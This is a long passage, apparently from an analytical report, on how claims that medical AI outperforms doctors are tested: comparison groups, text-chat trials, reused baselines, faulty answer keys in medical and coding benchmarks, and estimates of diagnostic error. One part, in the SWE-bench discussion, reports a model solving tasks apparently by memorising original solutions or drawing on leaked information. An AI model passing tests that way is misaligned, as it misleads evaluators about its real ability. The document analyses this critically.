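| 2025, most accurate setting and average doctor | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
| 2025, cheaper setting and average doctor | 79.9% | 19.9% | 4.0 |
| 2025, most accurate setting and best doctor | 85.5% | 41% | 2.1 |
| 2026, doctors without reference works | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| 2026, doctors with reference works | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency department cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

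This largely explains why the claim shrank from "four times" to "more than twice" as accurate. The scores of the system and of doctors without reference works hardly changed. If the doctors in the two conditions were otherwise similar, reference works raised doctors' scores by about 14 percentage points.

The set of cases may have changed. *SDBench*, the benchmark's current documentation by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes a new division of the cases into three sets, and the published results combine two of them. The original reason for banning online sources also still applies. A doctor who could search the internet might have found the published case, which would make 36% too high. But 36% is the better figure for most purposes, because hardly any doctor faced with a baffling patient would work from memory alone.

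Neither version tested specialists or teams. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the technology site TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams from several departments handle cases this difficult in real hospitals. Nori and colleagues had already written that no single doctor could realistically be expected to master the full range of these cases, and had asked whether such systems should be compared with an individual or a whole hospital team. The objection seems correct but limited. A score of 83% against 36% is strong evidence that the system has much broader knowledge than a generalist, but it doesn't show whether the system would beat a large hospital's existing arrangements for difficult patients.

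Part of this objection doesn't apply to the emergency cases, because generalists do see patients like these. The system's lead there was 33 points, still large but smaller than on the complex journal cases, where it beat doctors with reference works by 47 points. Neither set can be used to measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one. The journal cases, at least, included nobody who was healthy or had a harmless complaint, as Nori and colleagues pointed out.

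### Doctors who have to type

Sometimes the medium matters more than the reference works. Google's AMIE has outperformed primary care physicians in three published trials with patient actors, including the one with 159 scenarios described earlier. In all three, the physicians had to use text chat. The results, as summarized in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, were:

| Trial | Physicians | Measure | Physicians' score | AMIE's score |
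|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, 2025 | 20 | Right diagnosis among the first three | 76% | 90% |
| Saab and colleagues, 2026 | 19 | Right diagnosis among the first three | 68% | 80% |
| Liévin and colleagues, 2026 | 21 | Appropriate management plan at first visit | 72% | 95% |

Language models are built for text chat. A doctor who has to type can't examine the patient, hear their tone of voice or see their facial expressions, and probably asks fewer questions because typing is slow. The three trials can't show how much of AMIE's lead comes from the text format. To find out, researchers would need another group of doctors who saw the same actors in person or by video.

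Saab and colleagues tested a smaller part of the problem by letting patient actors share heart tracings, clinical documents and photographs of skin conditions. AMIE's lead was 12 points, compared with 14 in the earlier trial. The trials used different scenarios and models, so this is weak evidence that the lack of images was not what had held the doctors back.

The trial by Liévin and colleagues went beyond diagnosis. It covered 100 scenarios in which the patient returned for further visits, and it involved using clinical guidelines and drug formularies (lists of approved medicines). AMIE's lead was larger here than in the other two trials. This makes it less likely that typing alone explains AMIE's results, since doctors ordinarily write management plans anyway and can do so without seeing the patient's face. However, a doctor who learned less from the patient during the chat would also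 write a worse plan.

Whether text chat is unfair to doctors depends on the claim being tested. If a health service plans to offer consultations by text, doctors typing to patients are the right comparison, although they should get some practice first. If the claim is that AMIE takes a better history than a doctor, the doctors need to work as they normally do.

AMIE was also at a disadvantage in the comparison because its models were old by the time the results appeared. The Decoder noted that AMIE and MIRA, the German system whose study appeared in *Nature* at the same time, both ran on outdated base models. AMIE used versions of Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.5 and 2.0. Trials like these probably underestimate current systems, because the best AI systems improved enormously between 2024 and 2026 while doctors stayed about as good as they were.

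### Borrowed scores and real patients

Brodeur and colleagues used several types of comparison to test OpenAI's o1 model against more than 100 physicians, in six experiments on diagnosis and management. The December 2024 preprint had "superhuman" in its title, but the version published in *Science* in April 2026 was titled "Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician".

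The largest differences came from written cases. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, o1 scored 89% on management reasoning and the physicians 34%. On diagnostic reasoning, o1 scored 97% and the physicians 74%.

The 74% is the same as the score of unaided physicians in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. Several researchers, including Goh, worked on both studies, so the score was probably reused from the earlier trial. Reusing scores saves expensive physician time and lets researchers test each new model on the same cases without recruiting another fifty people. But the physicians and the AI then take the test at different times. If graders become stricter or more lenient between the two rounds, or know that every new answer comes from a machine, part of the difference in scores will come from the grading. The safest method is to have the same people grade the old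 human answers and the new AI answers, mixed together, without knowing which is which.

Reusing a baseline also means reusing its cases, and the 2024 trial had only six. With 50 physicians, researchers can estimate quite precisely how well doctors do on those six cases, but even adding more physicians wouldn't let them estimate performance on diagnosis in general with the same precision. A model that happened to be strong on two of the six would look much better than it would on a broader set.

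The emergency department experiment is the most informative part of the study because it used 76 real cases. Working from text, o1 gave a second opinion at triage, when a patient has just arrived and staff are deciding how urgent the case is. Its diagnosis was exactly right or very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for the physicians.

That difference of about 12 points corresponds to nine patients. The 95% interval runs from 56% to 77% for o1 and from 44% to 66% for the physicians. Since the intervals overlap, the result is less certain than those from written cases. But the overlap doesn't rule out a real difference. o1 and the physicians assessed the same patients, and comparing their results patient by patient can detect smaller differences than comparing the two intervals.

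The model led by 55 points on management cases, 23 on diagnostic cases and 12 on real emergency patients. MAI-DxO's lead was also smaller on ordinary emergency cases than on the journal's puzzles. Realism does not explain all of this variation, because the tasks and scoring methods also differ, and the little information available at triage limits how well even a perfect diagnostician could do. Still, the smaller leads are the better starting point for estimating how such a system would compare with doctors in a hospital.

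Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports the researchers' caution that the model worked from text alone, while doctors also have to take in images, sounds and nonverbal cues. This restriction may have affected both sides, since the model couldn't use an X-ray and a doctor giving a second opinion from the notes can't see that the patient is grey and sweating. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai health system in New York, who was not involved in the study, thought the model might be ready for use and that the open question was how to introduce it so that it improves care.

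### Doctors with and without AI

In every comparison so far, doctors competed against the system. Three older trials also tested doctors who could use an AI system. Two are by Goh and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 to physicians working on written cases based on real patients. The third, by McDuff and colleagues, used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the first ten suggestions. The scores in the table come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. The last column shows how much of the gap between the doctors' and the AI's scores closed when the doctors had the AI's help.

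| Trial | Doctors without the AI | Doctors with the AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (diagnosis, 50 physicians) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 (diagnosis, 20 physicians) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 (management, 92 physicians) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

Doctors with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any of the trials, which surprised some of the people who ran them. According to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, Jonathan Chen of Stanford, a senior researcher on the Goh trials, had said for years that a human and a computer together would do better than either alone, but concluded that the results challenged this view.

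The 2024 result is the most striking, because doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Perhaps they didn't ask it the right questions, or they saw the right answer and preferred their own. In the 2025 management trial, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Doctors may find it easier to use an AI system's help with management, because a good plan has many parts and they can add a forgotten item without changing their minds about the rest. However, the two trials used six and five cases respectively, so the difference in results may also come from the cases.

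The measurements from these trials are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are far behind current models and many doctors have since had years of practice with AI tools. But the design is still the best available. Because all three groups are in the same trial, with the same cases and graders, researchers can see what the AI can do alone, how it affects a doctor's performance, and how much of its ability is lost when a doctor uses it.

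Comparing the McDuff trial with Microsoft's study also suggests how much conditions can change the scores of similar doctors on similar cases. Without the AI system, McDuff's physicians found the right diagnosis 44.4% of the time, while Microsoft's doctors, working on cases from the same journal, did so 19.9% of the time. McDuff's physicians saw the whole case at once and could list ten possible diagnoses, while Microsoft's had to ask for each finding and commit to one diagnosis.

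### Whether the unaided doctor is still the right comparator

Some critics object that comparing AI with doctors who have no AI is pointless now that so many doctors use it. A hospital whose staff already consult a clinical AI tool will gain less from a new system than the scores of unaided doctors suggest, because they already have part of the benefit. A study that bars doctors from using AI also describes a way of working that is becoming rare.

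Researchers can reply that comparing a model with unaided doctors isolates what the model can do. If doctors may use any AI tool, a small gap between them and the system could mean that the doctors are excellent or that their tools are about as good as the system. Nori and colleagues gave this as one reason for their ban. An unaided baseline also stays useful for longer. The score of a doctor with AI depends on the tool, its version, and how well the doctor has learned to use it, so the result goes out of date along with the tool. Unaided doctors' performance changes slowly, so researchers can compare systems tested years apart.

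The reply is a good argument for including unaided doctors in a study, but a poor one for excluding everyone else, and it doesn't justify banning ordinary reference works. Doctors who use a textbook still show what people can do without AI. The *Science* version of the MAI-DxO study shows that access to reference works can matter a great deal.

The choice of comparison group should depend on the decision being made. Someone tracking the progress of AI can compare it with doctors who have their normal reference works but no AI. A hospital choosing between systems should compare doctors using one with doctors using the other. A health service that wants to let AI work without a doctor should compare it with doctors who have the same AI, since that is the alternative it would give up. On this last comparison, the three older trials favour the AI alone or, at best, show no benefit from adding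 the doctor.

That result is hard to take at face value, however, because "AI alone" in the Goh trials received a tidy written case. Someone had to talk to the patient, examine them and decide what to write down, so the AI's score includes human work that the comparison leaves out. If a doctor still has to do that work, the practical alternative to a doctor with AI is a doctor who collects the facts and then hands the decision to the AI. The AMIE and MAI-DxO studies are better tests in this respect because the AI has to ask for the information itself. But the answers come from a patient actor who has learned the case or a model that has the complete file, and both answer more reliably than many patients could.

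### What a claim should report

*Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* (2024), a comment in *npj Digital Medicine*, argues that such claims often lack specificity, context and empirical grounding. It offers researchers, journal editors and peer reviewers guidance to supplement existing reporting rules for machine learning in healthcare. Cowley and colleagues proposed a framework in 2022 for the human side of comparisons between AI and people in any field. Their criticism of benchmarks published without the number of people who took the test also applies to medicine.

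By these standards, "four times as accurate as doctors" is a poor claim, even though the arithmetic is right. It would be more specific to say that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of difficult published cases, while generalist doctors working alone diagnosed 36% with reference works and 22% without. The report should add that specialists normally take over such cases, that the doctors worked by text chat, and that MAI-DxO's lead was smaller on emergency patients. It should also give the number of doctors, the number of cases each completed, and the spread of their scores, as the 2025 preprint largely did.

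## Errors in the answer key

Every score so far has measured agreement with an answer key, which medical researchers also call the reference standard. Mistakes in the key can cause correct answers to be marked wrong, which can lower the score of the more accurate side, human or AI, more than the other's.

### Where keys come from

A later test result is often the most trustworthy answer key. If a radiologist and an AI system both read a scan, a later biopsy can usually show whether a shadow was cancer. But doctors mostly order biopsies for patients they suspect are ill, so a cancer that everyone missed may never enter the key. Biopsies can also miss a tumour, and some illnesses appear or clear up between the scan and the test.

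An answer key based on one expert's judgement is the cheapest to make, but it includes that expert's slips and habits. A majority vote removes many of the slips. If three experts are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same mistakes. A vote also gives doubtful cases a firm answer, which hides the doubt.

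When experts discuss an answer key until they agree, one who noticed something the others missed can point it out. But the group may also defer to its most senior or confident member, and readers can't tell from the final key which happened.

The patient's outcome is closest to what people care about, but it depends on treatment and luck as well as on the diagnosis. Some patients recover after a wrong diagnosis, and early treatment can remove the evidence that a diagnosis was right.

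Researchers often don't say how they settled disagreements between judges. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from language technology conferences in which people judged long AI-written texts. They checked each paper for 20 details that would help another team repeat the work. The median paper included seven, and none included all 20. Only 46% reported how much the judges agreed, and around 30% reported how they resolved disagreements. The most common method was majority vote (38%), followed by averaging (24%) and discussion (17%).

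These figures are low even though Mei and colleagues gave a paper credit for any mention of a detail. They studied reporting rather than accuracy, and a badly documented key may still be a good one. But readers can't check such a key, and researchers increasingly use these human judgements to decide whether an AI grader is reliable.

### What a faulty key does to a comparison

Suppose that a share *e* of a test's keys are wrong. Let *a* be a test-taker's accuracy on the questions with correct keys, and *m* the chance that the test-taker's answer matches a wrong key. The measured accuracy is

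a(1 − e) + me

The first term counts right answers that earn a point, and the second counts wrong answers that earn one.

Say that 6% of the keys are wrong. An AI system has an accuracy of 97% and an *m* of 0.1, while experts have an accuracy of 92% and an *m* of 0.5. The AI system's measured accuracy is 0.97 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.06, or 91.8%. The experts' is 0.92 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.06, or 89.5%. A gap of 5 points has shrunk to 2.3. With more wrong keys, the experts appear to be better:

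| Share of wrong keys | AI system measures | Experts measure | AI system's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.0% | 92.0% | 5.0 points |
| 6% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 2.3 points |
| 12% | 86.6% | 87.0% | −0.4 points |
| 18% | 81.3% | 84.4% | −3.1 points |

Nearly all of this comes from the difference in *m*. If both sides matched the wrong keys equally often, the lead at 6% would still be 4.7 points.

Treating *a* as accuracy on the whole test is valid only if a test-taker is as likely to know the answer when the key is wrong as when it is right. This isn't true in the example, because experts who match half of the wrong keys are wrong on at least half of those questions, not on 8%. If the experts get the other half right, and the AI system is right on every wrongly keyed question where it doesn't match the key, accuracy on the whole test is 89.5% for the experts and 96.6% for the AI system. The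 true gap is then 7.1 points, and the gap measured with the faulty key is about a third of that.

Experts may often match a wrong key because they learned from the same textbooks, guidelines and teachers as the person who wrote it. If a guideline has changed since the key was written, a doctor who gives the old answer is marked correct, while a system that answers from newer research is marked wrong. But an AI system can also match wrong answers more often than experts do (a higher *m*), for example if its training data included the test and its answers, or if a similar model wrote the key.

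A test can't show that a system is more accurate than the answer key. If 6% of the key's answers are wrong, a system that never makes a mistake scores 94%, and a system that scores 100% must have matched every wrong answer. This is a reason to be wary of perfect scores, such as the 100% OpenEvidence's Darwin model scored on MedQA. A practising physician who reviewed questions for *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, found some in MedQA that can't be answered because they refer to a missing photograph. A model can guess a few of these from the options, but getting all of them right suggests that it had learned the key, unless someone had removed the bad questions first.

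### Estimating accuracy without a trusted key

When several raters have judged the same cases, researchers can estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. The usual method is Dawid-Skene estimation, introduced in the late 1970s. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, it estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, a table of how often that rater gives each answer for each true answer. For example, a radiologist might recognize 95% of pneumonias but also see pneumonia in 20% of healthy lungs.

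The computer first treats the most popular answer to each case as correct. It then works out each rater's error rates against those answers, uses those rates to recalculate which answers are most likely, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. *DAiSEE* (2016) used this method to label video clips for boredom, confusion and similar states.

To recalculate the answer for a case, the computer scores each possible answer by multiplying its overall frequency by each rater's probability of responding as they did if that answer were true. For example, if half of all patients are ill, rater A is right 95% of the time, and raters B and C are each right 60% of the time, A might call a patient ill while B and C call the patient healthy. "Ill" then scores 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076, and "healthy" scores 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009. Dividing 0.076 by the sum of the two scores gives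 an 89% probability that the patient is ill, even though most of the raters said "healthy". According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the method does better than majority voting when raters have different patterns of error. An extension called GLAD also estimates how difficult each case is, much as item response theory does for exam questions.

The method's key assumption is that raters' responses are independent given the true answer (*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, 2019). Raters who tend to make the same mistakes violate this assumption. If B and C had the same teacher and always give the same answer, they will always form the majority, so the method will rate both as flawless and count every disagreement as A's error, even when A is right. Although the method can identify a careless rater, it can't detect a mistake that most of a profession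 makes.

### Audits of general and coding benchmarks

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, with questions that students collected from freely available online sources. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. The estimate includes unclear questions and questions with several right answers, so the share with wrong keys is lower.

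The error rate also varies widely between subjects. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had a fault, and about a third had the wrong answer in the key. For one question, the keyed answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. When Gema and colleagues kept only the sound virology questions, one Llama model's score rose from 57% to 93%, and its rank rose from 16th to first. The change in score is stronger evidence than the change in rank, because the original rankings were not very reliable, with scores within a few points of each other on 100 questions.

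Wrong answer keys are a worse problem in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, because of how its organizers chose the questions. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), they accepted a question for human review only if leading AI models failed it. This filter keeps hard questions, but also easy questions with wrong keys. For example, if 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and models answer 80% of the others correctly and match 5% of the wrong keys, the filter keeps 19 correctly keyed questions and nearly five wrongly keyed ones out of every 100 submitted. The share of wrong keys then rises from 5% to 20%.

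Human reviewers were supposed to catch such mistakes, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with its agent and human experts. According to the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, it found published evidence that directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. Some of these answers may still be right, because published papers also contradict each other. A September 2025 update to the post says that the benchmark's own team found an error rate of 18% in its own check. Even this lower rate is high enough to reverse the comparison in the invented example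 above.

The largest review, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside experts, AI models and internal reviewers together approved 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revised questions had faults only in the written explanation, so not all 1,143 had wrong answers in the key. On questions whose wording or answer changed, seven models scored between 8% and 20% with the old version and between 43% and 52% with the new one. Some of this gain may be circular, because Zhai and colleagues used answers from leading models to help find and repair the faults.

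In programming, the key is usually a set of automatic tests that the new code must pass. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, each approved by three developers. The research group Epoch AI had estimated in *SWE-bench Verified* that 5–10% of them had errors. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Those roughly 82 problems alone are 16% of the 500. The 59.4% rate is not an estimate for the whole set, because the company chose problems that a model often failed.

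The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the problem description. One problem could be solved only by code containing a function called "get_annotation", a name the description didn't include. A good engineer would fail this test, but a model that had memorized the original solution could pass. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible, and that there were signs the model had information about the later software. In such cases the faulty key favours the AI system over a human who hasn't seen the answer.

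Tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the software reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark, then found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

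### Audits of medical benchmarks

Medical answer keys contain some basic mistakes. For *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025), medical students removed a question about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing because the marked answer was wrong.

The most thorough medical audit is of MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate clinical scores, such as stroke risk, from patient notes. To produce the answer key, its developers used GPT-4 to extract the facts and a script to do the arithmetic. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which five copies of a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculated all 1,047 test answers without seeing the originals. The researchers accepted a new answer when at least four copies agreed, or when three agreed and another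 came close. By this standard, at least 27% of the original answers were wrong or belonged to questions with no computable answer. In one case GPT-4 had apparently mistaken haemoglobin for albumin, and one script counted part of a coma score twice.

Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 cases, chosen mainly because the old and new keys disagreed most on them. The new key matched the physician's answer in 74% of these cases and the old key in 20%. Because of how the cases were chosen, these percentages don't give error rates for the whole test. Some of the old answers that the AI rejected were evidently right. Only one physician answered each case, and five copies of one model will tend to share its misunderstandings. On the 887 questions with a reliable new answer, current models scored 16 to 23 points lower with the old key than with the new one.

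Companies also use benchmark answers to train models. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on the old key and another on the new key. The copy trained on the new key was 13.5 points more accurate on the physicians' 50 cases.

A faulty answer key can make an automatic grader look worse than it is. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of questions about hospital records, a physician's review found that faulty reference answers caused 63% of the grader's wrongful rejections. None of the reference answers to questions about changes in a patient's medication were correct, because software had confused drugs given in hospital with those prescribed on discharge. The physician worked on the project and was the only judge in this part of the audit.

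Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, looked for suspicious answer keys among 3,076 questions from MedQA and three other medical benchmarks. All twelve models in their main comparison disagreed with the key on 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. For example, one question asks whether the Barthel index, a measure of everyday abilities, is adequate on its own for measuring outcome after a stroke. The key is "yes", and all twelve models answered "no".

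Dawid-Skene estimation would probably favor the models' answers here, but the models learned from overlapping web pages and may share a mistake. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 65 of the 107 keys and 60 of the 445 keys on which the four leading models disagreed to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No doctor confirmed these verdicts. Removing the 125 questions left the ranking of the models unchanged, which is reassuring for comparisons between models.

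### Whether anyone rescores the humans

The audits of MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and MedCalc-Bench rescored AI models but gave no new human scores for comparison. Nananukul and Kejriwal took their human baselines from earlier work: 87% for experts on MedQA, 90% on MedMCQA, which uses Indian medical entrance exams, and 78% on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. The best model beat the baselines on MedQA and PubMedQA but fell short on MedMCQA, scoring 83.8%.

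Faulty keys might explain the experts' lead on MedMCQA, since all twelve models missed 48 of its 1,000 questions. If all 48 keys were wrong and someone removed those questions, the best model's score would rise to 838 out of 952, or 88.0%. The experts' score would change too, but nobody can calculate it without knowing which questions they got right. If a share *e* of the questions goes, a human score of *h* ends up somewhere between

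(h − e) / (1 − e) and h / (1 − e)

If the experts answered the same 1,000 questions, their new score would be between 89.5% and 94.5%, still 1.5 to 6.5 points ahead of the best model. The score would be at the lower limit if their answers matched every wrong key, and at the upper limit if they matched none.

Larger corrections to an answer key make old human scores useless for comparison with models marked on the new key. A model that gains 20 points from a new MedCalc-Bench key might seem to overtake doctors marked with the old one, even though neither the model's answers nor the doctors' have changed. Researchers can avoid this by keeping each person's answer to every question and re-marking them whenever the key changes. If the old answers no longer exist, researchers can test new people, as Faria and colleagues did when they corrected telephone transcripts and scored paid transcribers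 against them.

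## How mistakes are looked for on each side

With a sound answer key, researchers can mark every answer on a test. Ordinary medical work has no key, so a mistake comes to light only if somebody looks for it. The detection rate of an audit is the share of real mistakes that its reviewers find. If they never mistake good work for bad, then

observed error rate = true error rate × detection rate

Suppose doctors and an AI system both make mistakes in 10% of cases. If reviewers find 80% of the AI system's mistakes, its observed error rate is 8%. If other reviewers find only 10% of the doctors' mistakes, the doctors' observed error rate is 1%. The AI system then appears to make mistakes eight times as often as the doctors, even though their true error rates are the same.

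Reviewers also raise false alarms. If *e* is the true error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of sound cases that reviewers wrongly flag, the observed rate is

ed + (1 − e)f

Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, measured both *d* and *f* for one physician who used a 12-item questionnaire to review 389 primary care records. At least two earlier reviewers had found a diagnostic error in 129 of them. Without knowing which ones, the physician found 71% of these errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the other records.

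A third of those records contained errors, far more than in ordinary practice. If the true rate were 5%, the same physician would flag about 13% of records, and nearly three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms. Researchers can estimate the true rate with (observed rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*), where *d* is the share of records with errors that the physician flags and *f* is the share of error-free records flagged. But small changes in *f* greatly change the estimate. An observed rate of 13% implies a true rate of 5% if *f* is 10%, but 8% if *f* is 8%. The 71% detection rate is also measured only against errors found by earlier reviewers of the same records, so it doesn't account for mistakes that left no trace in them.

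### Where doctors' mistakes turn up

In chart review, the most common research method, a doctor reads a patient's record and judges whether a colleague made a mistake. Researchers usually count only missed opportunities, cases where the evidence available at the time would have allowed a correct or earlier diagnosis. A benchmark counts every wrong diagnosis, even if nobody could have known better. A Swiss study, *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, distinguishes missed opportunities from discrepancies and measures discrepancies because they are easier to define. Comparing an AI system's benchmark failures with doctors' error rates from chart review makes the AI system look worse, because chart review usually leaves out discrepancies that nobody could have avoided.

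Most records contain no error, so researchers often use trigger tools, which are computer searches for signs of trouble such as an unexpected hospital admission soon after a primary care visit. Al-Mutairi and colleagues took their records from an earlier project in which a trigger had flagged 886 records and the researchers had added 414 unflagged ones as controls. Without controls, researchers can't tell how many mistakes a trigger misses. It will tend to miss mistakes when the patient recovered anyway or went to another hospital.

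An autopsy can reveal a disease that nobody suspected, but autopsies are done only on patients who died, and on few of those. *Agreement Between Clinical and Anatomopathological Diagnoses in Pediatric Intensive Care* gives a recommended minimum autopsy rate of 25% of deaths in teaching hospitals, and reports that actual rates are often close to or below 10%. An autopsy also can't show whether a careful doctor would have recognized the disease in time.

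Incident reports depend on staff noticing a mistake and being willing to report it. A malpractice claim needs a patient or relative who suspects a mistake and is willing to sue. Both methods probably detect a very small share of mistakes, so neither is much use for estimating how common mistakes are. They can still help explain why mistakes happen, and *Factors and impact of physicians' diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan* describes claims as valuable for the patient's point of view.

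### Estimates of diagnostic error

The best-known American estimate of diagnostic errors outside hospitals is that they affect 5.08% of adults a year, or about 12 million people. It combines three earlier studies. Two used triggers, one for unusual return visits and one for neglected warning signs of bowel cancer, and the third followed up consecutive cases of lung cancer. Reviewers confirmed the errors from patients' charts, and the researchers extrapolated to the whole adult population.

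In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021) chose consultations at random from 21 English general practices instead of using triggers. Two doctors independently read each patient's notes from at least three months before the consultation to at least nine months after it. The doctors eventually agreed on a missed opportunity in 89 of 2,057 consultations, or 4.3%.

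Rates are higher in hospital. *Diagnostic Errors Are Common in Seriously Ill Hospitalized Adults* (Colliver, 2024) describes a study by Andrew Auerbach and colleagues at 29 American academic medical centers. They randomly selected 2,428 patients from more than 24,000 who had died in hospital or moved to intensive care after admission. Two trained physicians reviewed each record, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23% of patients and judged that such errors had contributed to 121 of the 1,863 deaths. *Another Step in the Journey to Combat Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, by Ahmed and Niven, reports that sepsis was the diagnosis most associated with error.

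These patients had all become critically ill or died, so the 23% doesn't apply to hospital patients in general. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewed 347 ordinary internal medicine patients in Switzerland and found errors in 15%. The errors harmed about one patient in eight. An American study of general medicine patients found harmful diagnostic errors in one in 14, according to HealthDay's *One in 14 Hospitalized Patients Face Harmful Diagnostic Errors* (2024). Marx and colleagues suggest that they may have found more because of their review process and broader definition of error.

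Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, multiplied the number of Americans who get each of 15 dangerous diseases by error rates from earlier clinical studies, without reviewing charts themselves. For stroke, 952,000 cases a year and a 17.5% error rate give about 166,000 missed or delayed diagnoses. About 94,000 of those patients die or become permanently disabled. The researchers repeated this for the other diseases, used average rates for related conditions, and reached 603,000 serious harms from vascular disease, infection and cancer. Earlier work suggested that these categories cause 75.8% of all such harms, so they divided by 0.758 to get 795,000 a year for all diseases, with a plausible range from 598,000 to 1,023,000.

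That total depends heavily on how the researchers counted cases. Counting only patients whose main hospital diagnosis was one of the diseases reduced it to 549,000. The main estimate implies that misdiagnosis contributed to 14.1% of American deaths, compared with 8.4% in studies of hospital autopsies. Newman-Toker and colleagues expected the autopsy figure to be lower and consider the results compatible, but the stricter count implies 9.8%, which is closer to the autopsy figure.

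The evidence on diagnostic errors in emergency care is even weaker. A federal report suggested that American emergency departments may misdiagnose more than 7.4 million patients. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* notes that the report extrapolated from four small studies, all done outside the United States.

| Estimate | Rate of diagnostic error | Share of what |
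|---|---|---|
| American outpatient care | 5.08% | Adults, each year |
| Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues | 4.3% | General practice consultations |
| Marx and colleagues | 15% | Internal medicine inpatients |
| Auerbach's study, reported by Colliver | 23% | Inpatients who died or moved to intensive care |
| Newman-Toker and colleagues | 11.1% | Patients with certain dangerous diseases |

None of these figures is "the error rate of doctors" that an AI system has to beat. Even in the work of Newman-Toker and colleagues, a patient with a dangerous disease has an 11% chance of a missed or delayed diagnosis, while someone visiting a doctor for any reason has a chance below 0.1% of serious harm from misdiagnosis. Their estimate also leaves out false alarms and unnecessary treatment, so an AI system that diagnosed sepsis in every patient would get a perfect score for sepsis by that measure.

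### How far reviewers disagree

The National Academies' *To Err Is Human* (2000) estimated that medical errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States. According to *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, the two studies behind that estimate neither defined "preventable" nor formally tested whether reviewers agreed about it.

Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer examined such judgements in 2001 by having doctors review 111 deaths at seven hospitals for American veterans. The reviewers judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but that only 6% were "probably or definitely preventable", according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. The same reviewers reading the same charts thus counted nearly four times as many preventable deaths under the looser definition. The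 news report gives the study's national estimate as 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year, far below the earlier one.

The reviewers may not have been neutral either. A reply published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) argued that after the publicity around the earlier figures, many physicians wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that things were not so bad. It also noted that 6% was close to the 8% in one of the studies behind those figures. Reviewers who compare AI systems with members of their own profession could similarly want their colleagues to do well, or want the AI to do well if they are enthusiastic about it.

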